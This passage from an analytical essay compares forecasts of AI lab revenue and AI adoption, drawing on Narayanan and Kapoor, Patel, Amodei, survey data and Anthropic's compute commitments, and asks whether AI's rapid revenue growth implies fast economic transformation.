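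They summarize their objection to claims of record adoption as "deployment is not diffusion". A company can make a new model available to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but diffusion depends on how many of them use it, for how long and for what. In a survey of American doctors, the share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024.

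Another of Narayanan and Kapoor's examples of slow diffusion is less convincing. Almost a year after OpenAI released "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used one on a given day. But Narayanan and Kapoor also report that use rose dramatically once GPT-5 began choosing the right kind of model automatically. Users needed a better product, which OpenAI could supply in one release, rather than years to change their habits.

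The four stages don't yield a revenue forecast. Narayanan and Kapoor decline to describe the world of 2035 or 2045 because they think people and institutions can still choose very different futures. Companies also start paying for AI during early adoption, long before they have finished adapting to it. Revenue could therefore grow quickly for years without contradicting the essay. If companies reorganized most of their work around AI within a few years, that would be much harder to reconcile with the essay.

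### Would human-like AI spread slowly?

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that people use diffusion as an excuse, and that companies aren't using AI more widely because the models still can't do most of the work. He borrows an example from the researcher Steven Byrnes, who points out that skilled immigrants join an economy quickly. Patel thinks an AI with human abilities should be easier to take on than any person, since it could read a company's files and messages in minutes. A company also risks choosing badly when it hires a person, whereas it could run as many copies as it liked of a model it already knew worked well.

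Patel thinks the models can't learn on the job. A human video editor gets better over six months by picking up the preferences of the boss and the audience. A model gives Patel work he might rate seven out of ten, and he has no comparable way to help the model improve.

He used revenue as evidence that the models were far from replacing knowledge workers. Knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, so companies would spend trillions on tokens if models could replace them. He wrote that the labs' revenue was short of that by a factor of 10,000. The factor was closer to 1,000, since OpenAI and Anthropic together had a run rate of about $30 billion at the time, but a gap of that size still supports his point.

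Anthropic's Dario Amodei described two exponential trends in a February 2026 interview with Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. The first was the growth of the models' capability, and the second, somewhat behind it, was their spread through the economy, which he called "fast adoption, but not infinitely fast".

His best evidence was that start-ups adopt Claude Code many months sooner than large companies do, even though a developer can set it up easily. At a large company, lawyers and security staff have to approve the tool, and executives have to justify the cost and plan its introduction to perhaps 3,000 developers. Missing capabilities can't fully explain the delay, because both kinds of customer are buying the same product. But the delay he described was many months, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect the whole process to take decades.

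The success of coding tools fits both arguments. Patel can say that coding grew quickly because models are unusually good at it, partly because a codebase contains much of the background that an employee would otherwise have to learn. On the podcast Cheeky Pint, Amodei attributed coding's fast growth largely to "societal diffusion". Programmers may be quicker than most people to try new software. Professions that are slower to adopt it would provide a better test. Patel's argument implies that if a model became as good at accounting as it is at programming, accountants' employers would buy it almost as quickly.

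Amodei has an interest in predicting fast growth, but his purchases of computing power were more cautious than his predictions about the technology. Anthropic had to order capacity one or two years ahead. A run rate of $10 billion would reach $1 trillion after two years of tenfold annual growth, but $250 billion if growth were fivefold. Amodei said buying enough computing power for the higher figure would bankrupt the company if growth were only fivefold. He was fairly confident that AI would match a "country of geniuses" within a few years, but thought trillions in revenue might follow one, two or even five years later.

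### The revenue paths they imply

Patel expected AI models to earn hundreds of billions of dollars a year by 2030. He expected them to earn trillions only once they could do most knowledge work, which he thought was one or two decades away. Amodei found it hard to imagine the industry not earning trillions before 2030. In the slowest case he considered plausible, revenue reaches the low hundreds of billions by 2028 and takes two more years to reach trillions.

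The table converts these statements into yearly multiples, starting from the two labs' $30 billion at the end of 2025. In these calculations, "by 2030" means the end of 2029, "trillions" means $2 trillion, and the "low hundreds of billions" means $200 billion. Including smaller AI companies in the starting figure would lower the multiples slightly.

| View | Implied revenue path | Yearly multiple |
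|---|---|---|
| Bass model, typical values, constant spending per customer | Slows as adoption rises from 5% to 25% | 2.1 falling to 1.4 |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | None given | |
| Patel | $200–900 billion by 2030 | 1.6–2.3 |
| Amodei, main expectation | $2 trillion by 2030 | 2.9 |
| Amodei, slowest plausible case | $200 billion at the end of 2028, $2 trillion at the end of 2030 | 1.9, then 3.2 |

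Amodei also thought that sufficiently powerful AI might sustain growth of 3 to 5 times a year, or even 10, after revenue had reached the hundreds of billions. He acknowledged that no company has ever done that.

Revenue that doubled every year through 2028 would fit both Patel's forecast and Amodei's slowest case. Their forecasts diverge after 2028. Patel expects revenue in the trillions only when models can learn a job as people do, while Amodei thinks existing methods may be enough. Revenue that more than tripled every year for a few years would be hard to reconcile with Patel's forecast, and also with the Bass model unless spending per customer rose steeply or much larger markets kept opening.

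## Has revenue beaten those expectations?

OpenAI and Anthropic were four to six months early in reaching most of the revenue that forecasters had predicted for them. The number of businesses and employees using AI has grown much more slowly, at about the pace the Bass model gives for an ordinary product. Most companies still report no effect on their profits or staffing. So revenue has beaten the forecasts, but that does not yet contradict the claim that AI will take decades to transform the economy.

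### Forecasts and outcomes

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of AI predictions, including his own. Superforecasters, the people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events, expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined run rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026. By Todd's count, the two labs had already reached $100 billion in July.

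Revenue also beat forecasts a year earlier. Around the end of 2024, the website AI Digest asked 421 people to predict the combined run rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI at the end of 2025. Their median answer was $16 billion. The actual figure was $30.4 billion, according to Epoch AI, which helped analyze the survey. The median forecast on the prediction site Metaculus was almost the same, $15.7 billion, though only seven people answered its 2024 question about the same three companies.

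*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) made a more aggressive prediction. It is a month-by-month scenario in which a fictional company, OpenBrain, leads the field as AI begins to automate its own development and soon surpasses humans. Kokotajlo and colleagues considered 2027 the most likely year for these events, but their median estimates were later. The scenario's revenue path, from FutureSearch's *OpenAI Revenue Projections to 2027*, has the leading company reach a run rate of about $100 billion by mid-2027.

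The labs also made projections for investors. In mid-2025, The Information reported that Anthropic's base case for the year was $2 billion of revenue and its optimistic case $4 billion, while OpenAI was aiming for $13 billion. That autumn, according to Epoch AI, OpenAI projected that its revenue would grow 2.3-fold in 2026, which implies about $30 billion.

The table compares these forecasts with the outcomes. It also includes two forecasts that look too high, Todd's own and one for OpenAI that FutureSearch published in autumn 2026.

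| Forecast | What it covered | Forecast ($ billion) | Outcome ($ billion) | Outcome ÷ forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, base case | Its revenue in 2025 | 2 | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| Anthropic, optimistic case | Its revenue in 2025 | 4 | 4.6 | 1.1 |
| OpenAI | Its revenue in 2025 | 13 | 13.1 | 1.0 |
| AI Digest survey | Run rate of three labs, end of 2025 | 16 | 30.4 | 1.9 |
| Metaculus | Run rate of three labs, end of 2025 | 15.7 | 30.4 | 1.9 |
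| AI 2027 | OpenAI's run rate, end of 2025 | 18 | about 20 | 1.1 |
| AI 2027 | Run rate of the largest AI company, September 2026 | 38 | 65 to 71 | 1.7 to 1.9 |
| OpenAI | Its revenue in 2026 | 30 | about 35, if the fourth quarter continues at a run rate of $50 billion | 1.2 |
| Superforecasters | Run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | 90 | 131 by the end of October | 1.5 so far |
| FutureSearch | OpenAI's run rate, end of 2026 | 63 to 68 | 50 at the end of November | 0.7 to 0.8 so far |
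| Todd | Run rate of the frontier labs, end of 2026 | 225 | 131 by the end of October, for OpenAI and Anthropic | 0.6 so far |

At the pace of 2025, revenue nearly doubled in five months, so a forecast that was too low by a factor of two was off by only about five months. The labs reached the AI Digest median of $16 billion around the end of July 2025, five months early, and the superforecasters' $90 billion around the start of July 2026, almost six months early. Anthropic passed the scenario's $38 billion in about May 2026, four months early.

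These results are not independent. The forecasts for 2025 were too low mainly because Anthropic grew ninefold that year, and those for 2026 mainly because sales of coding agents surged in the first half. A forecaster who missed either event would have been too low on every question that depended on it. Todd was also arguing that people underestimate AI, so he may have favored examples that support this, although he included his own forecast of $225 billion. The two labs would have to grow 72% in November and December to reach that level. Todd says he may have been too optimistic, but that the outcome should still fall within his confidence interval.

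More recently, forecasts have been too high rather than too low. After OpenAI's strong third quarter, FutureSearch assumed in its forecast that the company's run rate would be $63 billion to $68 billion by the end of the year. The run rate then stayed at $50 billion for two months. OpenAI itself seems to have planned for about $62 billion by the end of November.

Company projections need a different kind of caution, because a company that gives investors a forecast has a reason to choose one it can beat. Todd found that AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic about the technology, but Anthropic's revenue projections were far too low. OpenAI's projection for 2025 was almost exact, even though its accounts show only $867 million from SoftBank that year. SoftBank, one of OpenAI's investors, had promised to spend $3 billion a year on OpenAI's products, according to The Information.

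### Why the forecasts were too low

Half of the people who answered the AI Digest survey expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents had also predicted most of the technical progress well. On RE-Bench, a test of open-ended machine-learning work, their median forecast was 1.1 and the best score was 1.13. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, they forecast 40% and the result was 40.7%. They overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, where they forecast 88% and the result was 81%.

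Respondents knew roughly how good the models would be but still underestimated revenue by half. Epoch AI considers several explanations. One is that the survey's starting figure was out of date. The survey gave the three labs' current run rate as $4.7 billion, using an OpenAI figure from August 2024, but by the end of that year OpenAI and Anthropic alone were at $6.4 billion. Some respondents may also have confused run rate with the year's total revenue. This explanation is less convincing, because the survey gave them run rates to start from and few of those who explained their reasoning made that mistake.

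The old figure of $4.7 billion can account for about half of the error. The $16 billion forecast is 3.4 times that figure, and the same multiple applied to $6.4 billion would have given about $22 billion. The rest of the gap, from $22 billion to $30.4 billion, comes from revenue growing about 4.8 times instead of 3.4 times. Epoch AI gives the old figure less weight because many respondents wrote that they were extrapolating growth of two or three times a year. Even tripling $6.4 billion gives only $19 billion.

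Dwarkesh Patel has said that models get more impressive as fast as AI optimists expect, but more useful only as fast as skeptics expect. Epoch AI thinks the survey's results largely support this, but suggests that revenue may be an exception, because it grew faster in 2025 than even the optimists had predicted. However, revenue reflects only how useful buyers judge the models to be when they pay, and some of the year's spending was on trials.

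The AI 2027 scenario had a similar record. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, calculated that progress on their quantitative measures had been about 65% as fast as they predicted. They later raised the figure to about 75%, and by August 2026 *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put it at 70% to 90%. Revenue was one of the few measures ahead of the scenario, but OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion four months later than the scenario had predicted for a leading company.

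Some readers had considered revenue the scenario's weakest part. *Comments on “AI 2027”*, a 2025 critique, called its revenue forecast of $140 billion for 2027 implausible, partly because OpenAI didn't expect to pass $125 billion until 2029. FutureSearch, which had prepared the scenario's revenue forecast, described even OpenAI's slower target as "plausible in theory but highly implausible in practice" in an interview for Gradient Flow's *OpenAI’s $125B Claim*.

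The $140 billion figure is still untested, but revenue is ahead of the scenario so far. If the leading company's run rate grew at a constant percentage rate from $38 billion in September 2026 to about $100 billion in June 2027, it would pass $81 billion in late April 2027. Anthropic reached $81 billion in October 2026. Even the strictest estimate of Anthropic's run rate after the cloud companies' cuts is $59 billion, well above the roughly $42 billion the scenario implies for October.

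FutureSearch was less successful at predicting how the money would come in. It expected two-thirds of the $100 billion to come from agents that replace or assist workers such as assistants, customer service staff and engineers. It rejected API sales as a major source of growth. Agents have driven much of the growth, but FutureSearch had treated them as a separate business from the API, and companies pay for agents largely by the token, often through the API.

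### OpenAI's target of $100 billion in 2028

In October 2025, Epoch AI examined OpenAI's projection of $100 billion in revenue for 2028. OpenAI expected its revenue to grow by a factor of 2.3 in 2026, 2 in 2027 and 1.6 in 2028. Epoch AI concluded that OpenAI could "probably not" meet this projection.

Its main reason was that it had found no company that went from about $10 billion of yearly revenue to $100 billion in three years. Anthropic's growth has since weakened that reason. The company's revenue over twelve months passed $10 billion around April 2026, and its run rate six months later was $81 billion. Anthropic would be the first company to make the jump in three years if its yearly revenue reached $100 billion, about a quarter above its October run rate, by the spring of 2029. If one AI lab can do this, the records of carmakers and retailers are a poorer guide to the other lab's growth.

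Epoch AI also doubted that ChatGPT subscriptions could bring in enough revenue. OpenAI expected only $50 billion from ChatGPT in 2028. Reaching that would take the equivalent of 210 million people on its $20-a-month Plus plan, and in April 2025 it had 20 million paid subscriptions of all kinds. That doubt matters less now that businesses supply more than half of OpenAI's revenue.

Epoch AI also considered the size of the market. It assumed that people could do about 20% of the world's $110 trillion of economic output remotely. If AI made that work 10% more productive, the gain would be $2.2 trillion a year, and if AI companies captured a tenth of the gain, they would earn $220 billion. OpenAI would have needed almost half of that. But the generative AI industry had already reached a run rate of around $175 billion in June 2026. Epoch AI called its assumptions speculative, and they now look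 too low for 2028.

OpenAI also has less growth left to achieve. Its 2026 revenue should be about $35 billion, which is 2.7 times its 2025 revenue rather than the 2.3 times it projected. The next table shows what its 2028 revenue would be if its run rate were $50 billion at the end of 2026 and then grew steadily.

| Yearly growth in run rate from 2027 | Revenue in 2028 ($ billion) |
|---|---|
| None | 50 |
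| 1.3 times, the median for earlier companies growing from $10 billion to $100 billion | 74 |
| 1.58 times | 100 |
| 2 times | 144 |

Even if its revenue stopped growing, OpenAI would reach the $50 billion that Epoch AI had described as an impressive result for 2028. Growing 58% a year from such a high level is still very rare, although Nvidia has grown faster.

OpenAI's stall in October and November supports Epoch AI's doubts. Epoch AI had expected competition for this revenue, and OpenAI has since lost the lead to Anthropic while Google gains customers. The target is for 2028, so nobody has been proved right or wrong yet. On the evidence of 2026, the target looks about as likely as not to be met, whereas a year earlier meeting it would have been unprecedented.

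OpenAI's leaders have set harder targets since then. Ma (2025) reports that Sam Altman, the chief executive, hinted at $100 billion in revenue by 2027. That would require the run rate to grow 3.5-fold during 2027. Ghaffary (2026) reports that OpenAI forecasts revenue of more than $280 billion in 2030, which would require growth of about 1.7-fold a year from 2026.

### How many businesses and employees use AI?

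About a quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Among computing and publishing firms, the share is above 60%. The Bureau sends its survey to 200,000 businesses every two weeks and asks whether they have used AI in the past two weeks.

The Bureau changed the wording of its question, which complicates the trend. Tabarrok (2026) explains in *AI and Employment* that the Bureau first asked businesses only about using AI to produce goods and services. The share saying yes rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% by late 2025. In November 2025 the Bureau began asking about any business function, such as marketing or bookkeeping, and the share jumped to about 18%, mostly because of the new question.

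The survey also counts every business equally, regardless of size. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, plots the results by size. In figures the Bureau released on October 22, 2026, 40.7% of businesses with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 23.8% of those with 20 to 49. Since large businesses employ more people, the share of Americans who work for a business that uses AI is higher than a quarter. A September executive order tells federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence". If the Bureau puts that term into its question, the change may break the series again.

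In a Gallup survey from the third quarter of 2026, 16% of US employees said they used AI in their jobs every day, and 53% said they used it at least a few times a year. Daily use was 4% in mid-2024 and 8% in mid-2025, so it has roughly doubled each year. The answers depend on what people notice and remember, and Gallup counts an engineer who runs ten agents all day the same as a manager who asks for one summary.

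| Measure | Earlier | Latest | Yearly multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| US businesses using AI to produce goods or services | 3.7% (September 2023) | about 10% (late 2025) | 1.6 |
| US businesses using AI for any function | about 18% (late 2025) | about 25% (late 2026) | 1.4 |
| US employees using AI daily at work | 8% (mid-2025) | 16% (third quarter of 2026) | 1.7 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's combined run rate | $30 billion (end of 2025) | $131 billion (end of October 2026) | 5.9 |

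*The Year AI Went Industrial* reports that 44% of US companies in Ramp's payment data paid for AI tools in 2025, up from 5% in 2023. The Census Bureau's figure at that time was about 10%, partly because the Bureau then counted only use in production, while Ramp counts any paid AI tool. Ramp's data also covers only its own customers, and a business that has chosen a newer spending-software company is probably more willing than average to try other new software.

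AI has also spread a little faster than forecasters expected, though the gap is smaller than for revenue. According to Todd, most forecasters thought AI would assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the actual share was 5.7%.

The evidence that companies benefit from AI is weaker than the evidence that they use it. In a McKinsey survey from August 2026, 37% of companies said AI had affected their operating profit at all, about the same share as before. A company that saved only a few thousand dollars could have said yes. The answers are also managers' own judgments, and few companies can calculate what their profit would have been without AI.

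The Census Bureau has twice asked businesses how AI affected their total number of employees over the previous six months. In the winter of 2023–24, 2.8% reported an increase, 2.6% a decrease and 94.6% no change. Tabarrok reports that two years later, the shares were 2.3%, 2.0% and 95.7%. More businesses were using AI by then, but fewer reported any effect on staffing. The question can miss a firm that chose not to hire someone, because its total number of employees would not have changed.

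Economists at the Federal Reserve came to a similar conclusion from broader data. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) found that adoption was growing rapidly but that most firms used AI lightly or not at all. AI model makers already account for a noticeable part of the US software industry's output. Effects on jobs and economy-wide productivity still looked small, and Carollo and colleagues think the recent rise in productivity growth probably has causes that predate generative AI. They did most of their analysis in June 2026, so it doesn't cover the second half of the year.

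### How revenue can outgrow adoption

The share of businesses using AI rose about 1.4-fold in the year that the two labs' revenue rose more than fourfold. If the labs' number of business customers grew at the same rate as that share, average spending per business roughly tripled. This is a rough estimate because the labs also sell to individuals and to customers in other countries.

A small group of heavy users can produce such a result. For example, a company might have ten engineers who each use $100 of AI a month and 90 office workers who each use $10. A year later, it might have 15 engineers running agents at $600 each and 110 office workers using $12 each. The number of users would have risen by 25%, but the monthly bill would have grown more than fivefold, from $1,900 to $10,320. An employee survey would show modest growth, and a count of businesses using AI would not change, since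 this company already used it. Anthropic's accounts fit this pattern, because most of its growth came from existing customers and a few hundred of them probably supply half of its revenue.

The most common business uses of AI also differ from the uses that earn the labs the most money. Scribner (2026), in *How small businesses are really using AI around the country*, reports on a survey of 2,474 small-business owners who had completed a Goldman Sachs training program. Of these owners, 66% used AI for productivity, 64% for writing marketing material and 55% for strategy. Writing or debugging software came last, at 15%, yet coding is the largest use that outsiders can identify in Anthropic's revenue.

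We can learn little from revenue about the many people who use AI lightly or for free. If a survey covers only whether a business uses AI, its results won't show a tenfold rise in how much the business uses.

### From code to finished software

Using AI more doesn't necessarily increase output proportionally. In work that MIT Sloan described in September 2026, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. Downloads of that software did not rise to match.

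A calculation shows how both figures could be true. Suppose writing code is 36% of the work behind a release, and deciding what to build, reviewing, testing and fixing are the other 64%. If AI makes the coding 2.8 times as fast and changes nothing else, the total work falls from 100 units to 64 + 36/2.8, or about 77, and the same team can produce 30% more releases. Even if coding took no time, the team could produce only 56% more, so AI would have to speed up the other steps too to double the number of releases.

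The labs earn money at the first step. An agent that writes three versions of a feature uses about three times as many tokens as one that writes a single version, even if the company releases only one or none. Lab revenue can therefore grow in line with the 180% rather than the 30%.

Release counts are an imperfect measure of output, though. Most companies write some software only for their own staff, which public counts of releases and downloads omit. Some releases also contain more new features than others. And companies may need time to reorganize their reviewing and testing around agents, just as factory owners needed time to rearrange their machines around electric motors. If so, releases should begin to catch up with coding activity over the next few years. If they don't, customers will have less reason to keep raising their spending on coding agents.

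### Does this contradict theories of slow diffusion?

The spread of AI among users looks ordinary. With typical values, and assuming that every employee will eventually use AI daily, the Bass model predicts that daily use would rise from 4% in mid-2024 to 9% a year later and 18% in the third quarter of 2026. Gallup found 8% and 16%. For businesses using AI for any purpose, the model predicts a rise from 18% in late 2025 to about 26% eleven months later, and the Census Bureau found about 25%. Use of AI to produce goods and services grew more slowly than the model predicts, from 3.7% to 10% by late 2025 instead of 16%. Only Ramp's figures rose much faster than the model predicts.

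Such close matches are partly luck, since the ceiling could be well below 100% and a different definition of use would give different numbers. But the government and Gallup data are consistent with AI spreading no faster than past products did.

Revenue has clearly grown faster than the Bass model allows if each customer's spending stays constant. The error is in that assumption about spending rather than in the model's account of how new users arrive. Rising use per customer explains part of the difference, and new markets that opened when coding agents became good enough may explain the rest.

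The argument that economy-wide change takes decades is harder to test. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined run rate of $131 billion is only about 0.12% of world output. According to Todd, most of the forecasters who underestimated AI revenue did not expect large effects on output or employment by now, and there haven't been any.

Narayanan and Kapoor's view is compatible with these results, since companies can pay for AI long before they reorganize around it. But their warning that "deployment is not diffusion" applies less well to the labs' revenue, because they were objecting to claims based on how many people have access to a model, and Anthropic earns most of its money by charging for usage. By their own definition, which includes how much people use a technology and for what, AI has diffused quickly among programmers.

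Programming is therefore the first real test of their view, because it has the fastest adoption, the highest spending and results that are easy to check. If software companies reorganize around agents by about 2028 and ship two or three times as much useful software with the same staff, that would be strong evidence against a transition lasting decades, especially if law or accounting firms did the same within a few years. The equivalent in the general surveys would be a sharp rise in the share of businesses that report a change in staffing, now 4%, or an effect on profit, now 37%.

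People who expect a much faster transformation should become less confident if those figures are still flat in 2028 despite several more years of growing use and better models. They should also become less confident if the heaviest users cut spending while models keep improving, because those customers have the most experience of what the work is worth.

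## Can the growth continue, and what would that say about AI's effect on the economy?

OpenAI and Anthropic can't keep tripling their revenue every year for much more than six years, because by then their revenue would match the world's current economic output. Either their growth slows before that or AI changes the economy enormously. Growth could slow a lot and still leave a huge industry. Anthropic needs to grow by only about 45% a year to afford the computing power it has already ordered.

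### One jump or several?

Epoch AI offers two readings of the 2026 revenue surge. In the first, revenue jumped because coding agents became good enough to sell widely around the end of 2025, and growth will now slow as that market fills, just as OpenAI's growth slowed after the launch of ChatGPT. In the second, programming is only the first kind of work that AI does well enough to sell widely, and each new level of capability will start another S-curve in revenue.

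Even in the first reading, growth could slow and still be fast by ordinary standards. After ChatGPT, it slowed to threefold a year. Epoch AI describes a maturing industry whose annual growth multiple falls from 3 to 2, then to 1.5, then to between 1.2 and 1.3. If each step lasted a year, the two labs' combined run rate would go from $105 billion in August 2026 to $315 billion, $630 billion and $945 billion, and reach about $1.2 trillion, or around 1% of world output, in August 2030.

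The slowdown in the third quarter and OpenAI's stall in the autumn fit the first reading, but they don't rule out the second, which also allows for slow periods between jumps. To tell them apart, we would need to see revenue surge again because of work other than programming. Neither lab publishes the figures that would show this clearly.

One quarter's growth, whether fast or slow, is a poor guide to future growth. *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* (2026), an essay from the spring, pointed out that if Anthropic kept up its first-quarter pace, its run rate would reach about $800 billion by the end of the year. The essay predicted a slowdown within about three months and asked how long the company could keep growing at least tenfold a year. By June and July, the pace had already fallen to about 6.5-fold a year.

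### Falling prices and cheaper rivals

If prices fall by a quarter, usage has to quadruple for revenue to triple. An index of token prices for leading American models fell by almost a quarter between mid-July and August 2026, according to Benzinga's *OpenAI Annualized Revenue Tops $40 Billion Ahead of $1 Trillion IPO Push*. DoorDash and Airbnb had started using Chinese models to hold down their AI bills. OpenAI cut the price of Luna, a cheaper version of its GPT-5.6 model, by 80% and the price of Terra, another version, by 20%. Anthropic dropped a planned price increase for its mid-range model.

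OpenAI left the price of its flagship unchanged, so price competition was strongest for routine work. A lab can avoid some of this competition by selling a model that can do work its rivals' models can't. But if the leading models stop improving, the cheaper ones will catch up, and the labs will face price competition on everything they sell.

Lower prices can also increase usage enough to keep revenue from falling. After an 80% cut, usage has to grow fivefold for revenue to stay the same. The investment bank TD Cowen looked at requests sent through OpenRouter and found that use of Luna rose about 14-fold and use of Terra about fivefold. It estimated that revenue on OpenRouter rose 34% for Luna and 45% for Terra from the week before.

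Those figures don't fit together if they cover the same period. Fourteen times the usage at a fifth of the price would produce 2.8 times the revenue, so the usage figures may describe a peak and the revenue figures an average. Either way, revenue went up. But OpenRouter's customers can switch models very easily, so they probably react to prices more than most companies do. Some may also have switched from OpenAI's more expensive models, which would reduce OpenAI's overall gain.

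### Revenue from customers who break the rules

Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of its revenue came from customers who broke its rules, and warns that stricter enforcement could reduce growth. It has not forecast that it will lose all of this business or said when any loss might come, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026).

Even a total loss would matter little while growth is fast. A company that triples its revenue every year makes up a 7% loss in three to four weeks, while one growing 30% a year would need more than three months. The loss would also happen only once, whereas a price war can continue for years.

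### Scarce computing power

A lab needs chips to produce the tokens it sells. Anthropic arranges long-term capacity 12 to 18 months before it becomes available, so its orders in late 2026 largely determine how much it can sell in early 2028. When it orders too little, it has to rent capacity at short notice and pay much more, as it did in the third quarter.

One author raised this limit in the discussion beneath *Q1 2026 timelines update* (2026). Straight lines on a logarithmic chart pointed to revenue run rates of $100 billion for Anthropic and $60 billion for OpenAI by the end of the year. The author found it hard to imagine Anthropic getting so far ahead of OpenAI with less computing power. Anthropic would have to take chips away from research or earn much more from each one.

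Anthropic had reached $81 billion by the end of October, fairly close to that line. Its spending on computing fell from 1.7 times its revenue to 57% of revenue in a year, so it earned three times as much revenue per dollar of computing. If that ratio tripled again, computing would fall to 19% of revenue, which would leave little for training new models. Anthropic's revenue will therefore probably have to grow more closely in line with its computing power from now on.

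### What $900 billion of commitments implies

At the start of November 2026, Anthropic reported $895.4 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing and the buildings and power it needs. A week later it raised the total to $900.9 billion. The last column of this table is based on the schedule in EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

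| Period | Commitments ($ billion) | Average per year ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | 70.7 | 71 |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | 381 | 117 |
| 2031 to 2045 | 449 | 30 |

Anthropic can pay for the first year. Its October run rate of $81 billion is more than the $70.7 billion due, although it has many other costs. It also raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

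If Anthropic keeps spending 57% of its revenue on computing, its commitments of $117 billion a year for the next three years require revenue of about $206 billion a year. That is 2.5 times the October run rate. The middle of the period is about two and a half years away, so revenue would have to grow about 45% a year. That would be very fast for almost any other company of its size, but far slower than Anthropic has ever grown. Anthropic can still order more computing, so 45% is closer to the minimum growth it has bet on than to a forecast.

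Investors seem to have made a similar bet. PitchBook's *The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026) calculated that Anthropic's earlier valuation of $965 billion required revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030. Revenue would have to grow 50% to 60% a year from $81 billion in October 2026 to reach that range.

Ordering too much computing capacity could bankrupt Anthropic, as Dario Amodei has said, but ordering too little could send its customers to competitors. At a conference in December 2025, he said the company plans for a low-growth scenario near the 10th percentile, which it thinks it has about a 90% chance of exceeding.

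### Why commitments don't prove demand

Anthropic's commitments are good evidence of what the company expects. Its managers can see how much each customer uses, and they are risking the company's survival on their forecast. But they signed the contracts before knowing whether customers would want that much AI, and some of the capacity is for research rather than sales.

At the end of September, Anthropic's customers were under contract for $13.8 billion of future purchases, about a fifth of what Anthropic owed its suppliers over the following twelve months. Most customers can cut their spending at once, while some of Anthropic's supplier agreements require it to pay even for capacity it doesn't use. "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly", Anthropic wrote in its prospectus, which Kahn quotes.

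Some of the agreements are firmer than others. Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing until May 2029, but either company can leave with 90 days' notice, according to Inter Capital. That protects Anthropic if demand falls, but it also means SpaceX could take the computers back for its own models.

One optimistic forecast can also show up in several companies' figures. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026. By the end of June, it had also signed $321.4 billion of leases that hadn't started. Other companies put up the buildings, and Anthropic's promise to pay helps them finance the work. Anthropic's lease, the builder's loan and the builder's chip order all depend on the same forecast of Claude sales,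 even though they can look like separate signs of strong demand.

If the guess is wrong, the companies that build computing capacity for AI also suffer. Blodget wrote in October that Anthropic's slowdown was probably one reason share prices had collapsed at companies such as CoreWeave, which had borrowed tens of billions of dollars to build that capacity.

### From $105 billion to the whole world economy

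World output is about $110 trillion a year, a little over a thousand times the two labs' combined run rate of $105 billion in August 2026. If revenue is multiplied by m each year, it takes ln(110,000/105) / ln m years to reach $110 trillion. The last column of the table assumes the world economy also grows by 5% a year in current dollars.

| Yearly multiple | Years to 1% of today's output | Years to 10% | Years to 100% | Years to catch a growing economy |
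|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.1 | 4.2 | 6.3 | 6.6 |
| 2 | 3.4 | 6.7 | 10.0 | 10.8 |
| 1.3 | 9.0 | 17.7 | 26.5 | 32.6 |

Starting from October's $131 billion instead shortens the first path by only about two months. The result depends almost entirely on the growth multiple and how long it lasts, which is why Epoch AI calls the calculation very naive and uses it only to give a sense of scale.

AI revenue can also grow without adding to world output. Suppose an insurer pays contractors $1 million a year to process claims, then has AI do the same work for $300,000. AI revenue rises by $300,000, but the insurer's customers get the same insurance as before. World output grows only if the contractors produce something else. Output also includes only final products, so the price of the tokens the insurer buys is counted once, as part of the price of its policies.

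These distinctions don't remove the problem, which would arrive well before AI revenue matched world output. At a multiple of 3, the labs would add $5.7 trillion of yearly revenue in the fourth year, more than the $5.5 trillion that a $110 trillion economy adds when it grows by 5%. From then on, AI revenue growth would have to slow unless customers spent much less on other things, such as wages, or the world economy grew much faster than it does now. Either would be a bigger change than any earlier software company has caused.

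AI could become a very large industry even if growth slows soon. Epoch AI argues that if the labs' combined run rate passes $300 billion by August 2027, with models still improving until then, AI will eventually become a trillion-dollar industry even if the models never improve again. To get there from $131 billion at the end of October, the run rate would have to grow at a pace of about 2.7 times per year. But a trillion dollars is less than 1% of world output, so AI could be among the largest industries ever without transforming the whole economy.

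### Revenue as a forecast of takeoff

Some forecasters use revenue to estimate when takeoff might begin. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from useful tools to systems that transform research and the economy. The simplest method is to assume that revenue keeps growing at the same rate. *AI Futures Model* (2025), from AI Futures Project, the research group behind *AI 2027*, started with $20 billion of revenue, multiplied it by 4.1 each year, and reached $100 trillion around the end of 2031.

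The group gives this result some weight because AI could in principle do any job, so its market might not saturate as earlier markets did. But the group also calls the method somewhat silly, since every earlier fast-growing technology industry leveled off. Revenue trends also change often, and nobody knows how much revenue would show that AI can do what people do. The group therefore preferred to forecast what the models can do.

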